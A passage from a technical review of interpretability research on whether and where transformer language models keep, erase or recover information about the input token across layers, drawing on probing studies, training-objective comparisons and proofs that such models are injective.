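But when Lys and colleagues let the model learn where to weaken the vector, the learned gate started with equal weight on all 12 layers and gradually concentrated on the last one, which had been the second-best position in the fixed test. It also did better than a fixed cut on all four benchmarks. It improved on the ordinary model by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, though ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of that gain. If an unwanted input token were mainly a problem for the early layers, the gate should have settled on the first. This suggests that clearing away old material just before the output is at least as useful, and by then the old material includes far more than the embedding.

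### Why does Gemma keep its input?

Gemma-2-2B has tied embeddings and the same problem of tokens predicting themselves, yet its input token stays readable until about layer 17 of 26. In OPT-125M, which also has tied embeddings, the input token often stays top-ranked for more than half of the layers. Pythia changes sharply at the first layer without tied embeddings, so tying is neither necessary nor sufficient for the jump and cannot be the general explanation.

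The length of the embedding is a more promising explanation. Google's code for Gemma multiplies every embedding by the square root of its width before the first layer, a factor of 48 for this model. GPT-2 has no such step. All else being equal, an update three times as long as the unscaled embedding would be only a sixteenth as long as the scaled one, and the cosine after the first layer would be 0.998 instead of 0.32. The input would then stay readable until later layers added enough to outweigh it or actively removed it.

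All else may not be equal, because Gemma could have learned to write longer updates to match its longer embeddings. One test is to train the same small model with and without the scaling factor and see at which layer the input token stops being the top-ranked token. Another, which needs no training, is to compare the length of the first layer's update with that of the embedding in GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, which are nearly the same size and both use tied input and output embeddings. None of the studies above makes either comparison, so the difference between GPT-2 and Gemma remains unexplained.

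## Does the training objective decide whether the input fades or returns?

All the models discussed so far were trained to predict the next token, so each had to replace the input token with the predicted one somewhere in its layers. A model trained on a different task might not have to. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compared three training tasks and found that the input token fades in all three but returns in one.

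### One architecture, three tasks

They trained a small transformer, with 6 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers, on each task:

| Task | What the top state at a position is for | Text it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Predicting the next token | The current token and earlier ones |
| Masked prediction | Naming the original token at the same position | The whole sentence |
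| Translation | Giving a separate decoder what it needs to write the translation | The whole sentence |

The masked model is trained like BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Training selects 15 percent of the tokens and scores the model on predicting the original tokens at those positions. It replaces 80 percent of these with a blank marker and 10 percent with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. For translation, Voita and colleagues studied only the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence.

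All three models started from the same weights and read the same English text, from a set of 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs. The findings also held with other random starting weights, with English-French data, and with 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the objective completely. The next-token model can't look ahead, while the other two can, so a difference between it and the masked model could come partly from the direction of attention. The masked model also trained for a million steps, while the others trained only until they stopped improving.

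### What a layer should forget

Voita and colleagues expected the task to determine what each model forgets. They based this on the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good summary should keep. If X is the input, Y is the answer and h is the summary, the best h maximises

I(h; Y) − β · I(h; X)

The first term rewards information about the answer, and the second penalises information about the input, with β setting the size of the penalty. Suppose "Monday" and "Tuesday" are equally common and exactly the same words follow both. A summary that merges them keeps all the information about the answer and holds one bit less about the input, so it scores higher. A translator can't merge them, because they have different translations.

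A hidden state in a transformer also supplies information to other positions, for example when the text later repeats "Tuesday". The theory therefore doesn't predict that a next-token model will discard everything about the current token.

Training doesn't necessarily enforce the information bottleneck, because the usual loss rewards correct predictions and has no penalty for retaining information about the input. Voita and colleagues adopt an earlier argument by Tishby and Zaslavsky that deep networks move towards the bottleneck's optimum anyway. The measurements by Voita's team can show that a model loses information about the input, but not that it does so for this reason.

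### Counting bits with clusters

To measure forgetting, they estimated the mutual information between the input token and the hidden state at its position. Earlier work on tiny networks had divided each neuron's range into bins and counted how often each combination came up. With 512 numbers per state, even two bins each would give about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations, far too many to count. Voita and colleagues used clusters instead:

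1. Take the 1,000 most frequent tokens and collect the hidden states for 5 million occurrences of them, separately for each layer of each model.
2. Sort each layer's states into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors with an algorithm called k-means.
3. Replace each state with the number of its cluster.
4. Count how often each token falls into each cluster, and compute the mutual information from these counts.

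The last step uses the standard formula, where t is a token and c is a cluster:

I(token; cluster) = Σ p(t, c) · log₂( p(t, c) / (p(t) · p(c)) )

With only two equally common tokens, "is" and "was", the result would be 1 bit if no cluster contained both. It would be 0.53 bits if each cluster were 90 percent one token and 10 percent the other, and zero if each were an even mix.

This method avoids the main weakness of the logit lens because it never uses the unembedding. Rotating all the states leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the compass layer that made the logit lens fail would not change the clusters.

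Stretching the states along one dimension does change how k-means clusters them. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 1 for "is" and −1 for "was", while the second depends on the context and ranges from −100 to 100. K-means with a few dozen clusters would divide the states almost entirely by context and mix the two words, even though the first number still distinguishes them. A falling curve therefore shows that the token has less influence on where a state lies, but the token may still be recoverable from the state. Because mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, Voita and colleagues also checked their results with other methods.

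### The three curves

Information about the input token falls from layer to layer in the next-token model and, much less sharply, in the translation encoder. In the masked model it falls at first, then rises again in the top two layers. Every token was visible in this measurement, so the masked model was recovering a token it had received at that same position.

The paper plots these curves but doesn't report the size of the drop at layer 1. In a blog post about the study, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita describes the next-token model as forgetting its input gradually. But "gradually" is a loose term in a six-layer model, where each layer covers as much of the total depth as eight layers of the largest GPT-2. The study is therefore only weak evidence about whether the first layer is special, though it is good evidence about the direction of the three curves.

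Voita and colleagues also ran a second test without clusters. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most common. For each word, they mixed 1,000 of its occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words whose embeddings were most similar, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They measured what share of each state's nearest neighbours came from the same word, which would be about 10 percent by chance. The curves looked very similar to the first set, so the clustering step probably didn't create the pattern. But nearest neighbours depend on distance just as clusters do, so this test would also miss a word's identity if the state stored it in a few small numbers.

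The study also gives some support to nostalgebraist's guess that GPT-2 preserves rare tokens better. Voita and colleagues measured how much states change between neighbouring layers, using a method that ignores any change a linear map could undo. In the next-token and translation models, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones, although in the next-token model the difference shrank towards the top layers. The main curves cover only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, so they may exaggerate how much the input fades for a typical rare word.

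Voita and colleagues blocked attention to one token at a time and found that rare tokens also influenced other positions more than common ones did. In the next-token model, this influence was extreme at every layer, but it was no longer extreme when they retrained the model with 10 percent of its input tokens replaced at random. So a next-token model may rely heavily on rare tokens partly because its training text never contains random replacements.

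### Two different U shapes

The masked model's curve is literally a U, but it isn't the U that nostalgebraist expected in GPT-2:

| Part of the stack | Masked model | GPT-2, as nostalgebraist expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Current token | Current token |
| Middle | Less about the current token, more about its context | A poor match for both tokens |
| Top | Current token again | Next token |

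In BERT, a masked model, information about one token falls and then rises, forming a U. GPT-2's states are expected to move away from the input token and towards the predicted token, so finding a U in BERT doesn't show that GPT-2 should have one. It is therefore not anomalous that GPT-2 doesn't restore its input.

In the masked model, information about the input token rises again in later layers only because the input and the output are normally the same token. Voita and colleagues repeated the measurement using only positions where a random token had replaced the original, so that the input differed from the correct answer. Information about the random token fell with depth, while information about the original token rose. The next-token model showed the same two trends, with the next token as the answer.

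### How a position can regain what it lost

No layer can recover information that the whole layer below it has lost. Each layer computes its states only from the states below, so for all positions taken together:

I(token; all states after layer k+1) ≤ I(token; all states after layer k)

This rule, the data processing inequality, doesn't apply to a single position, because attention can bring in information from other positions. Suppose the state above "Hong" in "Hong Kong" loses the information about its token. The state above "Kong" may hold a copy from an earlier layer, and even without a copy, "Kong" is a strong clue to "Hong". The next layer can use either to restore the token without increasing the total information in the layer.

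In *Mask More and Mask Later*, Liao, Thulke and colleagues (2022) provide clear evidence that positions gain token information in this way. They applied the same estimator to a 24-layer masked model, but only at positions where the blank marker had replaced the token. The marker contains nothing about the missing word, so any information the state holds about that word must come from other positions. Most of this information arrived in the first few layers, and the rest came gradually.

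They also built models that process only the visible tokens at first and add the blanks just before the last two layers. After one of those two layers, the blanks already held about as much information about the missing tokens as they did at the top of the ordinary model. Evidently, a single layer can restore most of this information once earlier layers have processed the visible tokens.

These experiments don't prove that the 2019 model restored its visible tokens from context. Its estimator could also have produced a U-shaped curve if the token had stayed at its own position throughout, shrinking relative to the rest of the state and then growing again. Voita and colleagues favour restoration from other positions. Their result for randomly replaced tokens supports this, since the model has to replace a wrong token with a prediction from context. For tokens that were correct from the start,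 both explanations remain possible.

### A small detail of training brings the token back

The recovery depends on something more specific than masked prediction. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, trained four 24-layer models that differed only in how they corrupted the text, and applied the 2019 measurement to each. All four lost some information about the input token at first, but only two recovered it:

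| Graded tokens in training | How often a visible graded token is the right answer | Recovery in the last few layers |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks only | No visible token is graded | No |
| Blanks, plus some unchanged tokens | Always | Yes |
| Blanks, plus some random tokens | Almost never | No, and the input fades faster |
| BERT's mixture of all three | About half the time | Yes |

The input token returns in models that are sometimes trained to predict a token visible in their input. In the 2019 model, this applied to only a tenth of the 15 percent of tokens selected for prediction, or 1.5 percent of all tokens. But the input doesn't show which visible tokens count towards the score, so the model has to be able to predict any of them.

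If training replaces the selected tokens only with blanks, the top-layer state at a visible token has no effect on the loss, because the loss isn't computed there and no later layer uses that state. Training therefore gives the input token no reason to return. If some selected tokens are replaced with random ones and none are left unchanged, a visible token at a position where the loss is computed is almost always wrong, so the model does better by discarding it.

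BERT's mixture also discourages the model from simply copying its input to the output. Random and unchanged tokens are equally common, so when the model is scored on a position that shows an ordinary token instead of [MASK], that token is wrong about half the time. The model has to check the token against its context before repeating it.

This experiment is better evidence about the cause than the original comparison, because all four models use context from both directions and do almost the same task. Wettig and colleagues trained only one model of each kind for this analysis, but the pattern closely matches what each training objective rewards. But the recovery had little practical value. On most of the language tasks tested, the models with unchanged tokens did slightly worse after further training than the model with blanks only.

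### Larger models complicate the picture

More recent probing results don't divide neatly by objective. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", at several depths of each model. These are some of the accuracies for English:

| Model | Bottom | 25% | 50% | 75% | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (masked) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
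| GPT-2 XL (next-token) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B (next-token) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (next-token) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

BERT's accuracy falls throughout, while Gemma's and Qwen's partly recover after the middle. From the 2019 study, one would expect a recovery in BERT and a steady fall in the other three models.

The difference between dictionary forms and tokens probably doesn't explain the conflict. As a control, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label, which a probe can hardly learn without recognising the word form. Accuracy on this task falls from 0.76 to 0.41 in BERT-Base, while in Gemma it dips to 0.56 halfway up the layers, then rises to 0.63 three quarters of the way up.

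Two other things could explain why BERT's recovery doesn't appear. Rare words caused most of the probes' errors, and the 2019 curves left rare words out. BERT-style models also apply an extra trained transformation between the last layer and the token scores, so part of the recovery may happen after the last hidden state. Neither explanation has direct evidence, so the masked model's U-shaped curve is well supported for one kind of measurement but not for all.

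The partial recovery in next-token models has independent support. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the exact input token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and models built to compare the meanings of texts. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, somewhat higher later, and lower again near the end. So next-token training doesn't guarantee the steady decline that Voita and colleagues saw across six layers.

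The dip may occur because the middle layers compress everything. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the states within a prompt spread out. The spread narrowed sharply halfway through Pythia's layers but changed only mildly in BERT, a difference they attribute to the training objective. But compression alone can't explain why the input token becomes easier to read again. In Li and Subramani's data, most of the variation in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia lies in very few dimensions, yet the token continues to fade afterwards. Gemma and OLMo 2 show no such concentration, and in both the token does become easier to read again.

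None of these studies repeated the 2019 comparison at a larger scale with matched models, although suitable models exist. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) released pairs of encoders, trained on masked prediction, and decoders, trained on next-token prediction, in sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. It also released models that began with one objective and switched to the other, so researchers could test whether switching late in training is enough to bring the input token back.

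Evidence from diffusion language models hints that the training objective might not decide whether the input fades or returns. These models learn to restore corrupted text across a whole passage, much as masked models do. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, with the next-token model Qwen2.5 and with Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights. In LLaDA, the representations in neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, with larger changes later. Qwen2.5's representations change more from the early layers on, and Dream closely follows Qwen2.5 despite its diffusion training.

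LLaDA's early steps are small, but they could add up, so they don't show that the model keeps its input. If each of the 12 steps from layer 1 to layer 13 turned the state in a new direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between adjacent layers, the similarity between the first and last states would be only 0.54. Goel and colleagues didn't measure token identity, so how well diffusion models preserve or restore a visible token is still an open question.

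## Can trained probes still read the input token in later layers?

A linear probe can still identify most input words in the lower half of the largest GPT-2, although the logit lens stops ranking them first after one layer. In 2020, a reader of nostalgebraist's post proposed this kind of test, in which a linear map is trained from each layer back to the input.

Li and Subramani's control task comes close to the proposed test, because a linear probe has to recognise each word form to predict its random label. In the largest GPT-2, the probe was right for about 81 percent of words at the bottom of the stack, 66 percent after 12 of the 48 layers, 57 percent halfway up and 47 percent at the top. Accuracy fell by only about 16 points over those first 12 layers, so the first layer alone probably didn't cause a large drop.

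Li and Subramani wanted to know whether a probe could find what "walk" and "walked" have in common, and they used this control because a probe could pass that test by merely memorising word forms. Recognising word forms is what matters here, because the question is whether a probe can still read the input token. The test covers only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so it doesn't show what happens to commas or to "the".

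They also found that in OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B, probes for a word's dictionary form did best on early checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and got worse as the models trained further. The models seem to learn to overwrite the word as their predictions improve.

### Picking a token out of its own text

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, had already run a similar test on the 12-layer BERT. They call a hidden state identifiable if a learned map can lead from it back to its own input token. For each layer, they proceeded as follows:

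1. Run text through BERT and store each hidden state together with the input vector at the same position.
2. Train a map that takes the hidden state as close as possible to that input vector.
3. Apply the map to states from new text, and choose the nearest input vector from the same text.

The token identifiability rate is the share of correct choices. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so guessing would be right 1.7 percent of the time. With a linear map, the rate declined gradually with depth and was still 93 percent at the last layer. Without a map, choosing the input vector nearest to the raw state worked well up to layer 4, and then the rate fell steadily.

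A difference in task difficulty may explain why the 93 percent is so much higher than Li and Subramani's result for the same size of BERT, where a probe found the dictionary form for only 51 percent of words at the top layer. Brunner and colleagues' map has to choose between a few dozen candidates, while the dictionary probe has to choose from every dictionary form in its training data. Partial information about a word can be enough to pick it from a few dozen candidates but not from that much larger set.

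Each input vector in the BERT test is the sum of the token's embedding, a vector for its position and a vector for which of two sentences it belongs to, so the map can get some answers right by recovering the position. Many of the texts are pairs of sentences with nearly the same wording, and the map may even need the position to tell two copies of a word apart. Brunner and colleagues point out that, according to earlier research, BERT loses much of its positional information after layer 3, so position probably can't explain the whole result. Still, the 93 percent measures how well BERT preserves a token and its position together.

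The format of the states changes across layers. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 worked well there and generally better on the layers below. A plausible explanation is that the layer-1 map relies partly on directions that later layers overwrite, while the layer-12 map has to rely on directions that last through every layer.

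*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an untrained lookup failing. It compares each state in a BERT fine-tuned to judge film reviews with the embeddings of the entire vocabulary. In one review, the state above "ashamed" was closest to "ashamed" up to layer 9. At layer 10 a separator marker ranked first and "ashamed" second, and from layer 11 "ashamed" was no longer in the top five. At the last layer, many positions in the review decoded to "scenery", a word that doesn't occur in it. The fine-tuning may have made the top layers unusually hard to decode, because judging a whole review doesn't require preserving every word at its own position.

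### How identity survives mixing

Brunner and colleagues also measured how much of each state comes from its own token, and the answer is surprisingly little. They calculated how strongly a hidden state would respond to a small change in each input vector, and divided each response by the total:

share of input i in state j = ‖∂h(j)/∂x(i)‖ / Σ ‖∂h(j)/∂x(m)‖, summed over all inputs m

| After layer | Median share of the state's own token | States in which another token has a larger share |
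|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By this measure, more than two thirds of a typical state already comes from other tokens after the first layer. A map can still identify 93 percent of tokens from states in which the token's own share is about a tenth, because the other nine tenths are spread over dozens of tokens.

Suppose a text has 58 tokens whose vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, and a state is a weighted sum of those vectors. The state's own token has a weight of 10.7 and each of the other 57 has a weight of about 1.6, so the weights add up to 100. The state's cosine similarity would then be 0.67 with its own token and 0.10 with each of the others, so choosing the nearest token would identify the state's own token every time.

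This doesn't explain the states in which another token has the largest share. They make up 30 percent of states at the last layer, yet the linear map fails for only 7 percent. The layers must often store the token and its context in ways that a map can separate. For example, if a state's first number came from its own token and its second from a neighbour, the map could recover the token from the first number even if the neighbour contributed three times as much. Brunner and colleagues conclude that some "identity information" lasts through the layers, but leave open what form it takes.

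The mixing also depends on part of speech. From about layer 4, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep a larger share of their own states than determiners and prepositions. This fits the evidence that models preserve rare tokens better than common ones, since determiners and prepositions are among the most common words.

BERT is a favourable case for reading the input token in later layers, because its training sometimes includes predicting a token that is visible in the input, and it can use the words on both sides to do so. Neither is true of a model trained only to predict the next token.

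### Fading and erasure in Llama

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, using two next-token models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At every layer, they trained separate linear probes to identify the current token, each of the three tokens before it and the next token. Each probe was trained on 428,000 tokens of mixed text and chose from the model's entire vocabulary, which has about 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b and 128,000 in Llama-3-8b.

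On 273,000 tokens of new text, the probes gradually get worse at identifying the current and previous tokens through the layers of Llama-2-7b, and better at identifying the next one. This is much what nostalgebraist had expected of GPT-2.

This smooth average hides a sharp change at certain positions. Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts, such as one about the location of Mount Passel, and looked separately at the tokens of each prompt's subject:

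| Position in Llama-2-7b | What the probes find |
|---|---|
| Last token of a subject with several tokens | Accuracy for the current and previous tokens drops sharply in the early layers |
| First or middle token of such a subject | The decline is much milder |
| A subject that is a single token | The previous token stays readable almost 100 percent of the time |

The phrase "Star Wars" consists of the tokens "Star" and "Wars". Just above the embedding, the state at "Wars" should still clearly identify "Wars", and attention soon adds information about "Star". If the phrase follows the typical pattern, both tokens then become hard for the probes to read from that state, mostly within the first ten of the model's 32 layers. Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, and it does not occur in the state above "Star".

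They found the same pattern on the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, on names from Wikipedia, and in Llama-3-8b. So neither the short factual prompts nor a peculiarity of Llama-2-7b's vocabulary can explain it.

Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the probes fail on the last token of a name because their training text contained too few names. First, if the probes were bad at tokens that occur in names, they should also fail on the first and middle tokens, but they mostly don't. Second, the test phrases from inside and outside the subjects were about equally rare in the training text, where the typical phrase of either kind didn't occur at all.

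The accuracies still depend on the amount of training text. The 428,000 examples average 13 per token for Llama-2-7b and only about three for Llama-3-8b. Since a few tokens are extremely common, many others must have had no examples. Probes trained on more text might therefore identify tokens that these probes miss, especially in Llama-3-8b.

### Why the last piece disappears

Feucht and colleagues attribute erasure to the merging of neighbouring tokens into words and names, which Lad and colleagues propose as the first stage of inference. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, and "astern" is an unrelated word for the back of a ship. A state that still represented "astern" would be a poor basis for predicting what comes after "northeastern". The model can't look ahead, so it can only complete the merger at the last piece,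 which would explain why erasure happens there.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide causal evidence for this kind of merging. They split words that Llama-2-7b normally represents with a single token into two pieces, then compared the state at the second piece with the state for the whole word in the late layers. The match is much closer for some splits than for others. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gives a cosine similarity of 0.91, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gives only 0.48.

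They then used activation patching, which copies parts of one run into another. In one test, they inserted the second layer's attention output at "or" in the "poor" run into the same place in the "error" run. Over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53 percent of the gap between the second run and the first run's whole word. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, but copying the second layer's MLP output also closed 53 percent. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

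This effect is much larger for split words than what attention produces between ordinary neighbouring tokens. When Busigin and Pinter made the equivalent swap between ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6 percent of the gap, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure.

A model can predict badly if it fails to merge the pieces of a split word and overwrite the last one. Given "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7b predicts much the same continuations as for "advanced", including "technology". Given "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet". The "d" still dominates the state, and the model apparently treats it as the start of "draft" or "diet".

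A merged state can even resemble a token that was never in the input. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) splits text into single characters and compares the hidden states with the model's input embeddings. The states come to match the embeddings of whole-word tokens.

The evidence connecting merging to erasure is still indirect, because Busigin and Pinter didn't test whether the last piece becomes unreadable at the depth where the word forms. Their method also needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it leaves out words like "northeastern" that Llama-2-7b always splits. But the timing fits, since two-piece words are mostly complete by the third layer and six-piece words by the seventh, well within the range where Feucht and colleagues see erasure.

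Merging word pieces probably doesn't explain the jump in GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models, but models that, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position needed 5 to 10 layers to finish them. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds signs in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer that merging begins there. But GPT-2's input token also stopped ranking first at complete words such as "an", which have no pieces to merge.

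### What a failed probe shows

Information about the input token may survive erasure. If a state clearly represents "Star Wars", anyone who knows how to interpret it can work out that the last token was "Wars". A linear probe may fail to do this because it learned what "Wars" looks like in other contexts. Most of the test phrases never occurred in the probes' training text, so the probes had little chance to learn the connection. One could test this by training a probe on many sentences that contain "Star Wars" and other phrases ending in "Wars", then checking whether the token becomes readable again.

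Feucht and colleagues tried to use erasure to discover which phrases a model treats as units. They gave a phrase a high score if the probes could read its tokens at the second layer but not at the tenth, and a lower score if the same was true of tokens outside the phrase. On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 45 percent were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b, 5 percent of the sequences were multi-token words or names.

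The method also recovered very few of the multi-token words in the text, under 2 percent for Llama-2-7b and about 0.1 percent for Llama-3-8b, partly because it counted only sequences that it had picked out more than once. The average drop in the probes' accuracy still holds, but the low recall means that erasure isn't a reliable sign of a unit in any single case.

The evidence for erasure also comes from one model family, and the factual prompts are only those the model answered correctly. Feucht and colleagues didn't test invented towns or obscure people. If erasure comes from recognising a familiar unit, it should be weaker for names the model has never seen.

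Rizwan and colleagues also found the dip in the middle layers of two newer models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, using a different kind of probe. It multiplies the state by a learned matrix, then picks the token whose input embedding points in the most similar direction. For states of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 17 million entries, while a probe with separate weights for each of Llama-2-7b's tokens has about 131 million. The smaller probe can also identify tokens that were missing from its training text, because it uses the model's own vector for each token. But it may fail if a layer stores the token's identity in a form that one matrix can't convert back to the embeddings. Li and Subramani also found a dip in Gemma 2 with probes that don't use the embeddings, so this weakness probably doesn't fully explain the dip.

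In the layers where the input words are hardest to read from single positions, they still strongly affect the representation of the sentence as a whole. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" with a paraphrase and with a version that changes "inside" to "outside". A representation of meaning should place the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to the altered version. The models failed this test most often in the middle layers, where sentences with similar wording tended to lie closer together despite their different meanings.

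### Decodable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that a state contains information about the token, but later layers may not use that information. Llama-2-7b is a likely example. When a word is split into two tokens, the information needed to build the word moves from the first position to the second within the first two or three layers. After that, Busigin and Pinter could replace the state at the first position with little effect on the merged word. But in Feucht and colleagues' tests, the first token of a name stays fairly readable well beyond that depth. A probe in those later layers finds information no longer needed to build the word, although other positions might still use it for something else.

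GPT-2 small is another example. McDougall and colleagues' deletion test showed that the model can do without the original embedding after the first MLP, but a probe could still rely on that copy of the token.

A more direct way to test whether the model uses the information is to remove it and see whether the output changes. Li and Subramani mention one such method, called amnesic probing. It suits properties with few possible values, such as singular versus plural, because they may occupy only a few directions in the hidden state. Token identity is much harder to test this way. Llama-2-7b has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so the average states for different tokens probably differ in every available direction. Removing all linear information about the token could therefore erase nearly the whole state, and the model would then fail whether or not it had been using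 the token's identity.

Swapping the token's information is more practical than removing it. Researchers could run the model on two texts that differ in one token, copy the state at that position from one run to the other at a chosen layer, and check whether later predictions change. But this would copy everything in the state, including any prediction already formed there. A cleaner experiment would swap only the directions that a token probe relies on, then test the model on a task that requires the exact word, such as repeating "plasma" in nostalgebraist's example. If the model repeated the swapped-in word, those directions would be part of how it copies words. If it still repeated the original, they would hold a version of the token that copying doesn't depend on.

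## Is any information about the input lost at all?

In theory, a decoder-only model such as GPT-2 loses no information about its input. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost all parameter settings, two different prompts never produce the same final state at the last token. The result also covers earlier positions, because each token's state depends only on that token and those before it, so it is the same as if the prompt ended there. The final state at "chord" therefore determines both the token "chord" and all the text before it.

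Their theorem concerns the top layer, but *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends it to each layer separately. The state after GPT-2's first layer should therefore still determine the input token, even though the logit lens no longer ranks that token first.

### Why two prompts almost never collide

A collision means that two different prompts, s and s′, produce exactly the same state. If θ stands for all the model's parameters and r for the last-token state, the squared distance between the two states is

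h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide wherever h is zero. The proof shows that a randomly initialised model has no chance of starting at such a point, and that training can't move it to one.

It begins with the fact that h is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. A transformer combines additions, multiplications, exponentials and divisions by positive numbers. All of these are real-analytic, and so is any combination of them. A real-analytic function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. With a single parameter w, for example, (w − 2)² is zero only at w = 2, and a random draw from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly 2. The function max(0, w) isn't real-analytic. It is zero for every negative w, so a draw from a bell curve centred on zero would hit a zero half the time. With two parameters,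 the zeros of a real-analytic function typically form thin curves on a plane, which have zero area (measure zero).

The proof then has to show that h is not zero everywhere, and a single parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough. If the prompts end in different tokens, setting all the layers' weights to zero leaves only the last token's embedding and the position vector in the last state, and the two embeddings can differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy some information about it to the last position.

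This covers one pair of prompts. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has finitely many pairs, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

That leaves training. With loss L and step size η, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters to

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

The danger is that a step could flatten a whole region of starting points onto the collision set. With one parameter and a loss of θ²/2, a step size of 1 would do something similar, because it sends every starting value to 0. A step size of 0.1 multiplies each value by 0.9, which squeezes the values together but keeps them distinct. Nikolaou and colleagues show that with step sizes between 0 and 1, a transformer's training steps can stretch and bend regions of parameter space but can't flatten them, except on a set of measure zero. This holds for any finite number of steps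 and any choice of training batches. (Infinitely many steps would be a problem even in the small example, since they would shrink every value to 0.)

A layer could in principle cancel its input exactly, but under the theorem, a trained model has zero probability of doing so in a way that gives two different prompts the same representation.

### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The proof requires smooth activation functions in the MLPs. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models and model families, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and all qualify. Meta's OPT models don't, because they use max(0, x), which isn't smooth at zero. The proof also covers only models in which tokens can't attend to later tokens, so it doesn't apply to BERT. Anyone can still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

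The part about training is more idealised because it covers plain gradient descent, whereas large models usually train with a variant called Adam. Von Strauss argues that smooth versions of Adam also preserve injectivity, but excludes gradient clipping (capping the size of a step) and low-precision training, both common in large models.

Computers also can't store exact real numbers. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. Possible prompts of 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber possible states, and some of those prompts must share a last-token state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so we can infer little about ordinary text from this. But the theorem alone can't rule out collisions in real models, so they have to be studied empirically.

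### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They found no collisions at any layer of any model they tested. These are the smallest distances between any two prompts:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
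| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere the paper gives a different value for Llama's last-layer minimum, 1.274, so the exact figure is uncertain. Both values are far above the paper's collision threshold of 0.000001.

The distances grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the hidden states, so the growth alone doesn't show that later layers separate prompts better than early ones. In several Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss measured distances for the closest 1 percent of neighbours instead of the single closest pair, and divided them by the average length of the states in each layer. The scaled distances stayed roughly flat across layers. They are a better guide to what the next layer works with, because each layer normalises its input first.

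Both sets of distances compare whole prompts, so they provide little information about the current token. Two prompts that end in the same token probably lie very close together after the first layer, when the state still mostly reflects that token. This may be why the first-layer distances are so small. In the last layer, the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected were pieces of Python code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

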